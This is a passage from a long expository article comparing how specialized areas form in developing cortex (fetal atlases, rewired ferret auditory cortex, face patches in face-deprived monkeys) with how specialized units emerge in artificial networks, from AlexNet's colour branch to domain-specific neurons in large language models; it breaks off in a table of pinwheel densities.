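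Two atlases of fetal human tissue show how much of the final pattern of areas exists by the middle of pregnancy. In *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures*, Bhaduri, Sandoval-Espinosa and colleagues (2021) measured gene activity in 387,141 cells from six areas of the neocortex in the second trimester. Gene activity differed more between cell types than between areas. When the researchers sorted the cells into 138 groups with similar gene activity, 104 of the groups contained cells from more than one area.

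Even so, many genes differed in activity between areas, including in radial glia, the cells that divide to produce cortical neurons. The clearest contrast was between the prefrontal cortex at the front and V1 at the back, which had mutually exclusive patterns of gene activity. Intermediate areas differed more gradually. The area-specific patterns became more pronounced as cells matured into neurons, but these patterns also changed a great deal over time and had little in common with adult ones. Bhaduri and colleagues describe the result as "a partial early cortical protomap", which later development refines.

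Their method separated the cells from the tissue, so it could not show whether a change between two areas was gradual or abrupt. In *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification*, Qian, Coleman and colleagues (2025) measured 300 genes in intact slices. Their data covered more than 18 million cells from eight areas, at 15 to 34 weeks of gestation. Most areas blended gradually into one another along the front-to-back axis, but the types of neuron changed abruptly at the border between V1 and its neighbour V2 as early as week 20. The six cortical layers were also recognizable from their neuron types by week 22, about three months before they can be told apart under a microscope.

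The human cortex at mid-pregnancy looks fairly uniform, but its molecules vary from place to place, mostly gradually and with at least one sharp border. Neither atlas included experiments that disturbed the tissue to see what would change, so they can't show whether the V1 border came from the dividing cells or from signals carried by incoming axons.

Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete built a mathematical model in which a smooth gradient produces sharp borders. MIT's *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* describes their principle, peak selection, in which the gradient combines with competing local interactions. The model addresses grid cells, neurons outside the neocortex that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. These cells form distinct groups, each with its own spacing, although their physical properties vary smoothly from one end of the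 tissue to the other.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that patterns of activity with different spacings, s, compete at every point, and that the fastest-growing pattern wins. A property of the tissue, g, rises smoothly from 1 at one end to 2 at the other. The growth rate is

growth = F(s) − (s − g)²,

where F is the contribution of the local interactions. It equals 1 for spacings of exactly 1 or 2, and 0 for every other spacing. Where g is 1.4, a spacing of 1 grows at a rate of 0.84 and a spacing of 2 at 0.64. Where g is 1.6, the two rates are reversed. A spacing of 1.5 never does better than 0, because the local interactions don't support it. The winning spacing therefore jumps from 1 to 2 where g passes 1.5, although g itself has no jump.

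The model shows how smooth gradients could produce discrete modules. It doesn't establish that the border between V1 and V2 forms this way, and *The Impact of Ecological Niche* notes that how precise borders form between cortical areas is still poorly understood. Even finding the borders can be difficult. Homman-Ludiye and Bourne (2014), in *Mapping arealisation of the visual cortex of non-primate species*, compare two studies of the region beside V1 in the mouse. One traced connections and found seven areas, and the other used molecular markers and found two.

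### Thalamic axons and early activity

Once the cortex has some pattern of its own, that pattern helps determine which thalamic axons connect where. In one experiment, researchers grafted frontal cortex from fetal rats into the back of the cortex of newborn rats. Axons from the parts of the thalamus that normally supply the frontal cortex first grew to the frontal cortex, then turned and grew back through the cortex to the graft. The transplanted tissue had apparently kept enough of its frontal identity to attract the matching axons.

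Other transplants seem to show the opposite. *Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits* describes visual cortex from late rat embryos that developed barrel-like structures after researchers moved it into the touch cortex of newborns. It also describes neurons grown from embryonic stem cells that kept the molecular markers and connections of visual cortex after transplantation into motor cortex. These results may conflict less than they appear to, because nobody had examined the barrel-forming grafts at the level of single cells or molecules. Incoming axons may have imposed a barrel pattern on tissue that otherwise stayed visual.

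In mutant mice, cortical identity can shift without thalamic connections, and the reverse. In mice with 80% less FGF8, the patterns of cortical gene activity shift forward, but the thalamic axons end up in nearly normal positions. In mice without the genes Ebf1 or Dlx1/2, the axons shift but the cortical patterns do not. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori suggest that cues along the route steer the axons at first, and cues in the cortex correct their destinations later. If so, the shifted axons in the second group should reach their proper targets after birth, but those mice die at birth.

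Neurons are active before the senses work, and this activity may also influence how areas form. A study by the University of Minnesota and the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies found that the developing cortex can turn disorganized input into highly organized patterns (reported in Medical Xpress, 2024). This transformation appeared to occur entirely within the cortex. In ferrets whose eyes have not yet opened, activity forms similar modular patterns across different cortical areas. This suggests that the areas begin with similar local circuits, although different circuits could also produce similar activity.

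The effects of spontaneous activity are easy to mistake for the effects of seeing. In V1, neurons that respond mainly to the left eye alternate with those that respond mainly to the right eye, in bands called ocular dominance columns. Studies of cats, ferrets and monkeys have found these columns before any visual experience. Earlier studies of cats had suggested that input from the two eyes overlapped completely until visual experience separated it. That overlap was partly an artefact, because the brains were so small that the tracer leaked between the layers of the thalamus that serve each eye.

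Vision does affect the columns after they form. If one eye is closed during a critical period early in life, its columns shrink and the other eye's columns expand. Because experience can change the columns, it was easy to conclude that it had also created them. Spontaneous activity in each eye and molecules that guide the axons may both still help to form them.

### Sending vision to the auditory cortex

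Keeping an animal in the dark reduces the activity that reaches its cortex, but doesn't show whether the pattern matters. A stronger test is to give a cortical area input it doesn't normally receive and see what develops. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) did this with ferrets, which are born with very immature brains.

One day after the animals were born, the researchers cut off the normal input to the auditory part of the thalamus and destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that many axons from the eyes would otherwise reach. Some of these axons then grew into the auditory thalamus. The researchers left the connections from the auditory thalamus to the primary auditory cortex (A1) intact, so A1 developed with its usual thalamic connections, but these now carried signals from the eyes.

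In a normal ferret's V1, neighbouring neurons tend to respond best to lines of the same orientation. The preferred orientation changes gradually across the surface, and at some points, called pinwheel centres, all the orientations meet. When the rewired ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns and found an orientation map in A1 as well. Neurons there were as sharply tuned to orientation as those in V1. A1 in normal ferrets gave no measurable response to such patterns.

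The map was less orderly than the one in V1, with larger patches and about a quarter as many pinwheel centres per unit area. The connections within the cortex had also changed. When the researchers injected a tracer at one point to find the cells connected to it, those cells lay in separate patches in V1 but mostly in a continuous band in normal A1.

| Measure | Normal V1 | Rewired A1 | Normal A1 |
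| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual map |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of the connections | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

Mriganka Sur, who led the work, told MIT News that rewired auditory cortex has "less graceful organization" than V1. A plan built into auditory tissue may explain the difference, but the input may account for part of it, because the rewired cortex received most of its signals from a different class of retinal cell than V1 does.

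Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a companion study of what these ferrets experienced. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light, using lights that only the normal hemisphere could process. When the researchers then presented a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the side for lights. If activity in auditory cortex always felt like sound, they should have gone to the side for sounds.

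The ferrets might still have been using some remaining normal visual pathway on that side, so the researchers destroyed the visual part of the thalamus there. Performance hardly changed. When they destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding correctly to the lights, which shows that the rewired cortex had been contributing to visual behaviour and not merely responding to light. The ferrets could still respond to sounds, but this is not very informative because the other hemisphere still had a normal auditory cortex.

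Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but dispute the usual conclusion. In their strict sense, an area has reorganized only if it receives a new input, performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal animal, and uses both in behaviour. Surgery had given the ferrets' auditory cortex a new input, and the cortex had an orientation map. But the behavioural task only required the ferrets to detect a light, which does not depend on orientation. Makin and Krakauer argue that the cortex may have applied a generic computation, signal detection, to the new input. They note that the original researchers had also suggested that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the sense.

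Besides detecting a light, the ferrets could distinguish striped patterns of different fineness through the rewired pathway, though less sharply than through the normal one. That still doesn't require an orientation map. A more decisive experiment would be to train the ferrets to tell orientations apart with the rewired side, then destroy the auditory cortex and see whether they lose the ability.

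The objection is therefore strong against the claim that auditory cortex became visual cortex, but weaker against the claim that input shapes cortical circuits, since the orientation map and the changed connections developed only in the rewired animals. If primary sensory areas share a generic circuit, that would help explain how similar tissue can come to process sound in one animal and light in another. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the result would extend to areas with a different structure, such as prefrontal cortex, and nobody seems to have tested this.

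The experiment also doesn't show how V1 normally develops. Grove and Fukuchi-Shimogori point out that although visual activity can produce an orientation map, it may not be what usually produces one. They describe another experiment, in which researchers removed both eyes from young opossums before the visual pathways had formed. As adults, the animals had a smaller V1 in its usual place, still recognizable by its cell structure, even though its neurons responded to sound and touch.

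### Faces

Face-selective areas are harder to explain than V1 because they lie several steps from the eyes and seem to serve one biologically important category. They also appear in similar positions in almost every member of a species. This looks like evidence for an innate face area. The best way to test that idea is to find out when these areas develop and whether they develop in an animal that has never seen a face.

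In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues (2017) scanned four macaques repeatedly from infancy as they grew up among other monkeys. Patches that responded more to faces than to objects appeared at about 200 days of age. The patches hardly moved after that, and each monkey kept its own slightly different arrangement. Selectivity increased mainly because responses to objects weakened, and much less because responses to faces grew.

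Some organization was present earlier. At one month, the future face patches already responded more to films of monkeys than to films of traffic or landscapes. But blurring the faces into large pixels did not reliably change the response at that age, so the patches were probably responding to shapes or movements in the monkey films rather than to faces as such.

Arcaro and Livingstone (2024), in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, review their experiment with monkeys that had never seen a face. People cared for the monkeys from birth while wearing masks, and dividers hid the other monkeys in the room. The young monkeys could still see human hands and bodies, and could hear and smell other monkeys. After a year, they had no face-selective areas. Areas selective for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places, so the lack of face areas did not come from a general failure of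 visual development. (Researchers have since tried similar deprivation on artificial networks.)

When they viewed pictures freely, normally reared monkeys looked mostly at faces, and the deprived monkeys looked mostly at hands. When the deprived monkeys were later allowed to see faces, their face-selective responses never became as strong as those of normal monkeys. This could be because there is a critical period for learning about faces, or because monkeys with an established interest in hands don't look at faces enough to catch up.

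If the areas need experience to form, a theory must still explain why they form in the same places. Arcaro and Livingstone attribute this to maps of the visual field, which the visual cortex contains from birth, well before it has any face areas. Neurons in these maps that serve the centre of vision tend to respond more strongly to small, curved shapes, while those that serve the periphery tend to respond more strongly to larger, straighter ones. Faces are full of curves and monkeys look straight at them, so learning about faces should mostly change the regions that serve central vision. Scenes fill the periphery and contain many long, straight lines, so they should affect other regions.

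Unlike the view that the face area is innate, this account predicts that intensive early experience with something evolution can't have prepared the cortex for will also produce a specialized area in a consistent place. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart developed areas selective for them, in similar places across monkeys. Literate people have an area selective for text that illiterate people lack, and people who played a lot of Pokémon as children have regions selective for its characters.

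Some human evidence is harder to reconcile with this account. Newborn primates prefer to look at face-like images, and people blind from birth have face-selective responses in the temporal lobe. Blind people may acquire these responses by touch, but that alone would not explain why they appear in the usual place. In 2026, researchers found that brain activity in 130 two-month-old infants was already organized by visual category. However, two-month-olds have seen a great many faces, and activity that differs between categories may also reflect simpler visual features, as it seems to have done in the month-old monkeys. The infant result suggests that category structure appears earlier in humans than previously known, but does not show that it appears before experience.

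On balance, the evidence suggests that development before birth determines where the primary areas lie, how their maps are oriented, and which parts of the later visual cortex are best suited to which kinds of shape. Experience then strongly influences which categories get their own area and how selective that area becomes. The text area shows that a specialization can occur in the same place in millions of people without being innate, provided that they have similar cortical maps and a common reason to learn.

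## How specialized parts form in networks

In an embryonic cortex, chemical gradients make the front different from the back before any sensory signals arrive. The units in an ordinary layer of an artificial network, by contrast, all start with random weights drawn from the same distribution, so before training no position in the layer is more likely than any other to end up with, say, a face detector. Training can still give the units very different functions, but which unit ends up with which function depends largely on chance.

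### Why units can trade places

In the simplest case, a network has one hidden layer, meaning a layer between its input and its output. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights w, applies a simple function g to the total, and passes the result on through an outgoing weight v. With three hidden units, the output for an input x is

y = v₁g(w₁·x) + v₂g(w₂·x) + v₃g(w₃·x).

Let g replace negative numbers with zero, as many networks do, and suppose that training on two inputs, p and q, has produced these units:

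| Unit | Computes | Outgoing weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | p − q, or 0 if that is negative | 2 |
| B | q − p, or 0 if that is negative | −1 |
| C | p + q, or 0 if that is negative | 3 |

If p is 3 and q is 1, then A gives 2, B gives 0 and C gives 4, so the output is 2×2 − 1×0 + 3×4 = 16. If A and B swap positions and each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, the output is −1×0 + 2×2 + 3×4, which is still 16. The original and rearranged networks give the same output for every other input too, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Both sets of weights have to move, because if A and B swap only their incoming weights, the output becomes 2×0 − 1×2 + 3×4 = 10.

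Three units in a layer can be ordered in six ways, so six different settings of the weights give exactly the same function. A layer of n units has n! equivalent versions, where n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. That is 3,628,800 for ten units and about 10¹⁵⁸ for a hundred. In a deeper network, the total is the product of the numbers for each layer.

Training doesn't make any particular ordering of a network's units more likely. Gradient descent applies the same rule to every unit, so if two runs see the same data in the same order, and one starts with two units swapped, it will also finish with them swapped. Random starting weights are equally likely to come in any order, so the finished units are too. If two runs with independent random starts both produce specialized units A, B and C, the chance that the units appear in the same order is 1 in 6. Only experiments can show whether both runs will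 produce A, B and C, because the symmetry doesn't guarantee it.

### What random starting weights do

The starting weights have to differ from unit to unit. If several units began with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they would compute the same thing, receive the same correction at every step, and remain copies of one another. Random starting weights prevent this. A unit that happens to respond slightly more to horizontal edges than the others will receive different corrections, and training can turn that small difference into a large one.

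Random weights also produce some selectivity before training. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) showed pictures of faces and 15 other classes to an untrained image network with randomly shuffled weights, and found units in its last convolutional layer that responded selectively to faces. These units are selective but not specialized, because the untrained network has no task that depends on them.

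It is less obvious why training should give individual units distinct roles. If a layer's output goes straight into another linear step, the network could replace two units' outputs, A and B, with the mixtures (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, and the next layer could undo the mixing. The network would still compute the same function, but neither unit would have a distinct role.

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested whether real networks mix their units in this way. They used the units of several image networks to predict one person's fMRI responses to photographs, then repeated this with only the most useful fraction of the units. In some transformers, a small set of the original units predicted the responses better than an equally small set of random mixtures, even in layers where the network's function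 gave no reason to prefer the original units. The same transformer design concentrated its useful information in fewer units when trained to match pictures with text, or trained without labels, than when trained to classify pictures. Robinson and Bonner's leading explanation is that common training algorithms keep a separate running record for each weight, which gives the individual units a special status. Their experiment did not test this explanation, and a unit can help predict brain activity without being specialized.

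### What does fix a position

The symmetry holds only within a layer. A unit can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a unit that combines edges into curves has to be in a later layer than the units that detect the edges. This constraint doesn't fully determine which layer a specialized part forms in. In the bracket-matching transformer, the specialized attention formed in layer 1 with one seed and in layer 0 with another.

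The positions of a network's inputs and outputs are also fixed. A given input always carries the same pixel, and the training labels put the output for "dog" in the same place in every run. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, also have a fixed spatial layout. Each of their units, called a channel or filter, checks every location in the image for one small pattern and produces a map of where it occurs. The map always has the same layout, somewhat like the map of the visual field in V1, but nothing determines which channel will detect which pattern.

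Engineers can also divide a layer into branches, groups of units that cannot exchange information until a later layer. This sets the boundaries between groups in advance without specifying what each group should learn.

### AlexNet's two halves

The best-known example of branches is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had five convolutional layers and three further layers, and they trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their graphics processors had only 3 GB of memory each, so they put half of the network on each of two processors. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, each half received input only from the same half of the previous layer, while the third layer received input from both halves of the second.

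The first layer of Krizhevsky and colleagues' network had 96 filters, 48 on each of two processors. After training, the filters on one processor mostly ignored colour and detected edges and stripes of various orientations, while most of those on the other detected colour. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that this split appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights, though which processor detected colour could vary.

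AlexNet's two halves can trade places between runs because they have the same design, and chance decides which one gets the colour filters. These filters recur as a group, but they appear on the second processor in only about half of all runs. The order of filters within each half is also arbitrary, though the filters are not perfectly interchangeable, because AlexNet scales down each filter's output according to the activity of the filters numbered next to it.

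This evidence is thin by present standards. The claim is a single sentence that doesn't give the number of runs, and it is based on how the filters look, not on ablation.

Voss and colleagues (2021) followed it up in *Branch Specialization*, an article in the online journal Distill. They found the same division between colour and black-and-white when they retrained AlexNet, when they split the first layers of other architectures into two branches, and when they trained on photographs of places instead of objects. In AlexNet's later layers, which also have two halves, they saw at most dozens of small clusters and could not be sure that these weren't noise.

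Voss and colleagues found clearer cases in InceptionV1, an image network whose layers have four branches of unequal size. In one layer, all 9 units that distinguish colour from black-and-white were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. In the next, all 30 units related to curves were in a branch with 96 of 480. If units were placed at random, the probabilities of this clustering would be below 1 in 10⁸ and 1 in 10²⁰. They calculated these probabilities after noticing the clusters, which overstates the evidence, but the probabilities are so small that this hardly matters. A more serious problem is that these branches had larger filters than the others, which might suit certain features. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers work at a similar scale and contain similar features, so filter size alone should have produced the same clusters in both.

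InceptionV1's branches differ in design, so they aren't interchangeable as AlexNet's halves are. If retraining produced the same specializations, each should also appear in the same branch as before. But Voss and colleagues had carefully characterized only one specialized branch of curve detectors, and their impression that similar branches are common elsewhere was anecdotal.

"Branch Specialization" proposes that branches specialize through a feedback loop. Once the early part of a branch has a few colour filters, the later part can most easily learn features that use colour, which rewards the early part for forming more colour filters. The paper also suggests that branches may only reveal a grouping that would form without them. In InceptionV1, the first two convolutional layers have no branches, yet the main pattern in the strength of the connections between them separated colour units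 from black-and-white ones. The next most important pattern seemed to follow how fine or coarse the units' preferred detail was. This suggested that a first layer with four branches would divide by fineness as well as colour, and a small network built to test this did.

So an ordinary layer may contain the same groups of units as a branched one, but with each group's members scattered through the layer. In a comment published with the article, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes write that many neuroscientists would expect each cortical area to need its own developmental instructions. In these networks, separating the pathways was enough for specialized groups to form. However, the halves of AlexNet were completely separate for two layers, and Béna and Goodman's two-module networks specialized only weakly until almost no connections remained between the modules.

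### Faces and objects

Colour filters are next to the input and detect a simple feature. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network without branches would also separate two whole tasks, recognizing faces and recognizing objects. The network learned to identify 1,714 people and 423 categories of object, according to Miao and Dobs (2025) in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*. For each task, the researchers then found the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal harmed performance most. Removing the face filters lowered accuracy on faces from 92.5% to about 30%, and removing the object filters lowered accuracy on objects from 52.3% to 21.2%.

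Such losses are almost guaranteed, like those on the diagonal of an ablation matrix. More informatively, the two tasks relied on distinct sets of filters, although nothing in the architecture required this. Dobs and colleagues also found separation for other visual categories, to varying degrees.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied a network trained by contrastive learning, a method that needs no category labels. The network still developed units selective for faces and for other categories. The more strongly pictures activated the face-selective units, the more recognition suffered when the researchers silenced those units (a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the change in performance). These deficits depended on how the silenced units were tuned, regardless of where they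 were in the network. Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers also weakened the response to faces in the sixth, so the selective units in different layers seem to form a connected pathway.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an AlexNet from random weights on pictures without human or other primate faces. Software and two human raters screened the ImageNet photographs for these faces, including those in cartoons and artworks, which left 662,619 pictures in 736 categories. The researchers compared this network with a standard AlexNet trained on the full set.

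They then trained new classifiers on top of each network's fifth layer, this time using faces, to see what that layer's features could be used for.

| Measure | Deprived AlexNet | Standard AlexNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling faces from objects | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Telling 133 people apart | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective channels in layer 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Response to faces ÷ response to the next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |

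The deprived network's features were slightly worse for detecting a face and slightly better for telling people apart. Its two face-selective channels responded only 29% more to faces than to the category with the next-strongest response, and they responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces. The standard network had four face-selective channels, which responded more strongly to upright faces. Xu and colleagues found one or two face-selective channels in each of five further deprived networks, again with weaker selectivity than in the standard network.

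Xu and colleagues conclude that a face module can form without experience of faces, but "module" seems too strong a word. They counted a channel as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to any of 204 other categories, by a statistically significant margin. The layer has 256 channels, so an even spread across the 205 categories would give each category about one channel, which is close to the one or two found for faces. They also did not ablate the channels, so they showed selectivity but not specialization. The standard network had seen almost twice as many pictures, in more categories, which could account for some of its sharper selectivity.

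The safer conclusion is that features learned from other objects can support a good deal of face recognition, and that seeing faces makes the response to them much more specific. Xu and colleagues note that the face-deprived monkeys also had weak and variable responses to faces in the part of cortex where face areas normally form, so these monkeys are not a clear contrast.

### Four domains in large language models

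A language model learns one task, predicting the next token, and has no separate outputs for grammar and arithmetic, so any division between kinds of thinking has to come from the text and from training. In August 2026, Han and colleagues published the broadest test so far of whether such a division exists. They chose four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Their 46 tasks included choosing between "is" and "are", deciding whether a rubber duck will float, and judging how someone feels after losing a competition.

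The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, they kept only the problem pairs for which the model answered both versions correctly. They then used attribution patching, the approximate scoring method described earlier, to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most.

The average overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For sets of equal size, this means that tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their neurons, and tasks in different domains about 6%. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone produced four groups that matched the domains well (0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

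To check that the neurons had the predicted effect, the researchers ablated those selected for one task and measured accuracy on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain (number of tasks) | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
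| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language (8) | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (20) | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average loss of 25.9 points is high largely because 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain come from formal reasoning. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The difference between losses within and outside the domain was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning.

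Han and colleagues checked whether shared vocabulary could explain the grouping of the tasks, since physical problems mention objects and social ones mention people. They compared the wording of the prompts by four standard measures, and the best measure recovered the domains much less well than the neurons did (0.39 against 0.78).

They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which gets 77% of the language pairs right but at most 9% in any reasoning domain, usually because it ranks the same answer higher for both versions of a problem. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. This shows that the tasks and method don't automatically produce the four domains. The result is a weaker control for what the capable models are doing, because when a model can't solve a problem, the method has no successful computation to trace. Almost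 any theory would therefore predict the absence of shared neurons for reasoning in GPT-2 small.

### How strong the separation is

The modules are less self-contained than the averages suggest. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share about sixty times as many neurons as expected by chance. Part of this overlap may arise because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. The separation also weakens as the sets grow. Overlap within domains is 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Some of that decline is a mathematical effect of comparing larger sets, but in the model on which the researchers repeated the ablations, removing the top 5% lowered performance by 43 points within the domain and by 17 points in other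 domains.

The size of the effect also depends on how the neurons are ablated. In the main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on the other version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one 32-billion-parameter model, setting each neuron to its average activity instead reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still larger within domains than across them. These neurons evidently carry information that can lead the model to a wrong answer, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

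Some tasks within a domain are also closely related. Three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these", and several arithmetic problems appear once in digits and once in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt format. These similarities could raise the overlap within a domain, although different kinds of task within a domain, such as mathematics and code, also shared more neurons than tasks from different domains did. The choice of tasks may help explain why Hanna and colleagues, who used a more varied set of formal language tasks, found little overlap among the circuits for those tasks.

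Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks in human brains, so their assignment of tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. They also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer and left out attention heads, so they could have missed shared mechanisms elsewhere.

The researchers argue that the brain's need to save energy can't be necessary for this kind of organization, because training does not penalize a language model for using more neurons. These models also had no wiring cost, which some researchers have built into other networks. They suggest instead that specialization reduces interference. A model that has to follow grammar, motives and physical events in the same passage may do better if it represents them separately, and learning about one is then less likely to damage what it has learned about another. This explanation is plausible,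 but the study did not test it.

### A shared pattern in unknown places

The pattern of overlaps was similar in all six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between the models' overlap matrices. This is good evidence that the organization recurs across architectures and companies, but not that the same neurons recur. The measure ignores a neuron's position within its layer, so reordering the neurons within every layer, along with their weights, would not change a model's overlap matrix. This is also why the measure can compare models of different sizes.

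The correlation also provides little evidence about the effect of the seed. The six models differ in architecture, size, data and training, though two of the families supply two models each. Their agreement suggests that a new seed would probably preserve the broad pattern, because a seed changes much less. But it doesn't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the seed, or whether each domain would have the same number of neurons in the same layers. Researchers would have to train one architecture several times on the same data with different seeds to find out. That would take a lot of compute, since the smallest of the six models has 24 billion parameters. GPT-2 small takes little compute to retrain, but it lacks most of the structure in question.

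### Disagreement about social reasoning

Earlier searches for such modules had mixed results. Han and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Badr AlKhamissi and others used the "localizer" method from brain imaging, which compares activity on material that requires an ability with activity on similar material that doesn't. AlKhamissi's team identified units that mattered for language, but their results for reasoning were inconsistent, and they found no strong evidence of localized units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend.

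In February 2026, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tried again with a much larger set of stories in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They tested whether language models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. In 20 models from four families, they selected up to 1% of units that responded differently to stories about mental states than to control stories, such as one about an outdated bus timetable. They set these units to zero and compared the damage with the damage from zeroing the same number of units that had shown the least difference.

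On average, silencing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than silencing the control units did. The extra damage was small. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, silencing the theory-of-mind units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25, only 0.06 more than silencing the control units. The theory-of-mind units did not clearly matter for tests of general language ability, but the researchers could not show that silencing them damaged pragmatics more than general language. Only three of the eight ways of selecting units produced the predicted difference from the controls. Selecting units with stories about what speakers intend to communicate did not, even though these stories should be closest to pragmatics.

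Shared units for theory of mind and pragmatics can be consistent with Han and colleagues' four domains, because both abilities involve reasoning about other minds and could belong to one social module separate from grammar. That explanation fits less well with another result: silencing the theory-of-mind units affected entity tracking (following where things are as a story changes) about as much as the two social abilities. A story about a false belief usually requires the reader to remember where an object was and where it is now, so the selected units may serve this more general function. Tsvilodub and colleagues also take this possibility seriously. Social reasoning also showed the smallest losses in Han and colleagues' ablations, and it currently has the weakest support of the four proposed modules.

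## What can stay the same between two brains or two networks

Han and colleagues compared six language models and found similar patterns of overlap between tasks, without matching individual neurons across models. Whether these models have "the same" organization depends on what has to match. Trott proposes five possibilities, which he calls axes of correspondence.

### Five ways to match

Trott's main example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head attends to what followed the first "Ada" and raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it.

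| Axis | What has to match | Example in brains | Example in networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | What a part does, wherever it is | Two people each have an area that supports reading | Models of different sizes contain heads that continue repeated sequences |
| Developmental | When it forms | Face patches appeared in infant macaques at about 200 days | Induction heads follow similar courses during training |
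| Positional | Where it is | V1 is at the back of the cortex in mice and humans | Induction heads tend to lie at similar relative depths |
| Relational | What it works with | V1 receives its input from the visual part of the thalamus | An induction head works with a previous-token head |
| Configurational | The geometry of weights or activity | Two mice have similar activity patterns for neighbouring places in a maze | Two networks have similar activity patterns for similar pictures |

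A claim about position can be absolute ("always layer 3") or relative ("about halfway through"). A relative claim makes more sense when comparing models with different numbers of layers.

The configurational axis covers two kinds of geometry, and one can change while the other stays the same. The first is location in weight space, where each weight is a dimension and a trained network is a single point. Swapping two units moves that point, so two equivalent networks can lie far apart. The second is the arrangement of activity patterns. In the earlier example with units A, B and C, the inputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) produce the patterns (2, 0, 4) and (0, 2, 4), which are √8, or about 2.8, apart. If A and B swap places, the patterns become (0, 2, 4) and (2, 0, 4), and the distance between them is unchanged. Distances between activity patterns are therefore easier to compare across networks than weights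 are.

Trott strictly requires only that two circuits have the same function to count as the same circuit, though matches on the other axes add confidence. In his measurements of language models, heads that attend to the previous token formed at similar times in different training runs, but much less reliably in the same places. Circuits in cortex, where researchers have studied these axes for longer, can also match on one axis and differ on another.

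### Orientation maps

Cats and primates, like ferrets, have an orientation map in V1. Keil and Wolf (2011), in *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, compare the patches around a pinwheel centre, where all the orientations meet, to the spokes of a wheel. A full turn around the centre passes through every orientation once, in clockwise order in some pinwheels and anticlockwise order in others.

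To compare maps of different sizes, researchers calculate

ρ = n × Λ²,

where n is the number of pinwheel centres per square millimetre and Λ is the typical distance between neighbouring patches that prefer the same orientation. Enlarging a map lowers n and raises Λ² by the same factor, so ρ stays the same. Sharma and colleagues counted 4.5 pinwheel centres per square millimetre in normal ferrets. If Λ were 0.84 mm, ρ would be about 3.2.

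Schottdorf, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Random Wiring, Ganglion Cell Mosaics, and the Functional Architecture*, applied one automated method to maps from four species.

| Animals | Sample size | Pinwheel density (ρ) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ferret | 82 | 3.14 | 3.06–3.23 |
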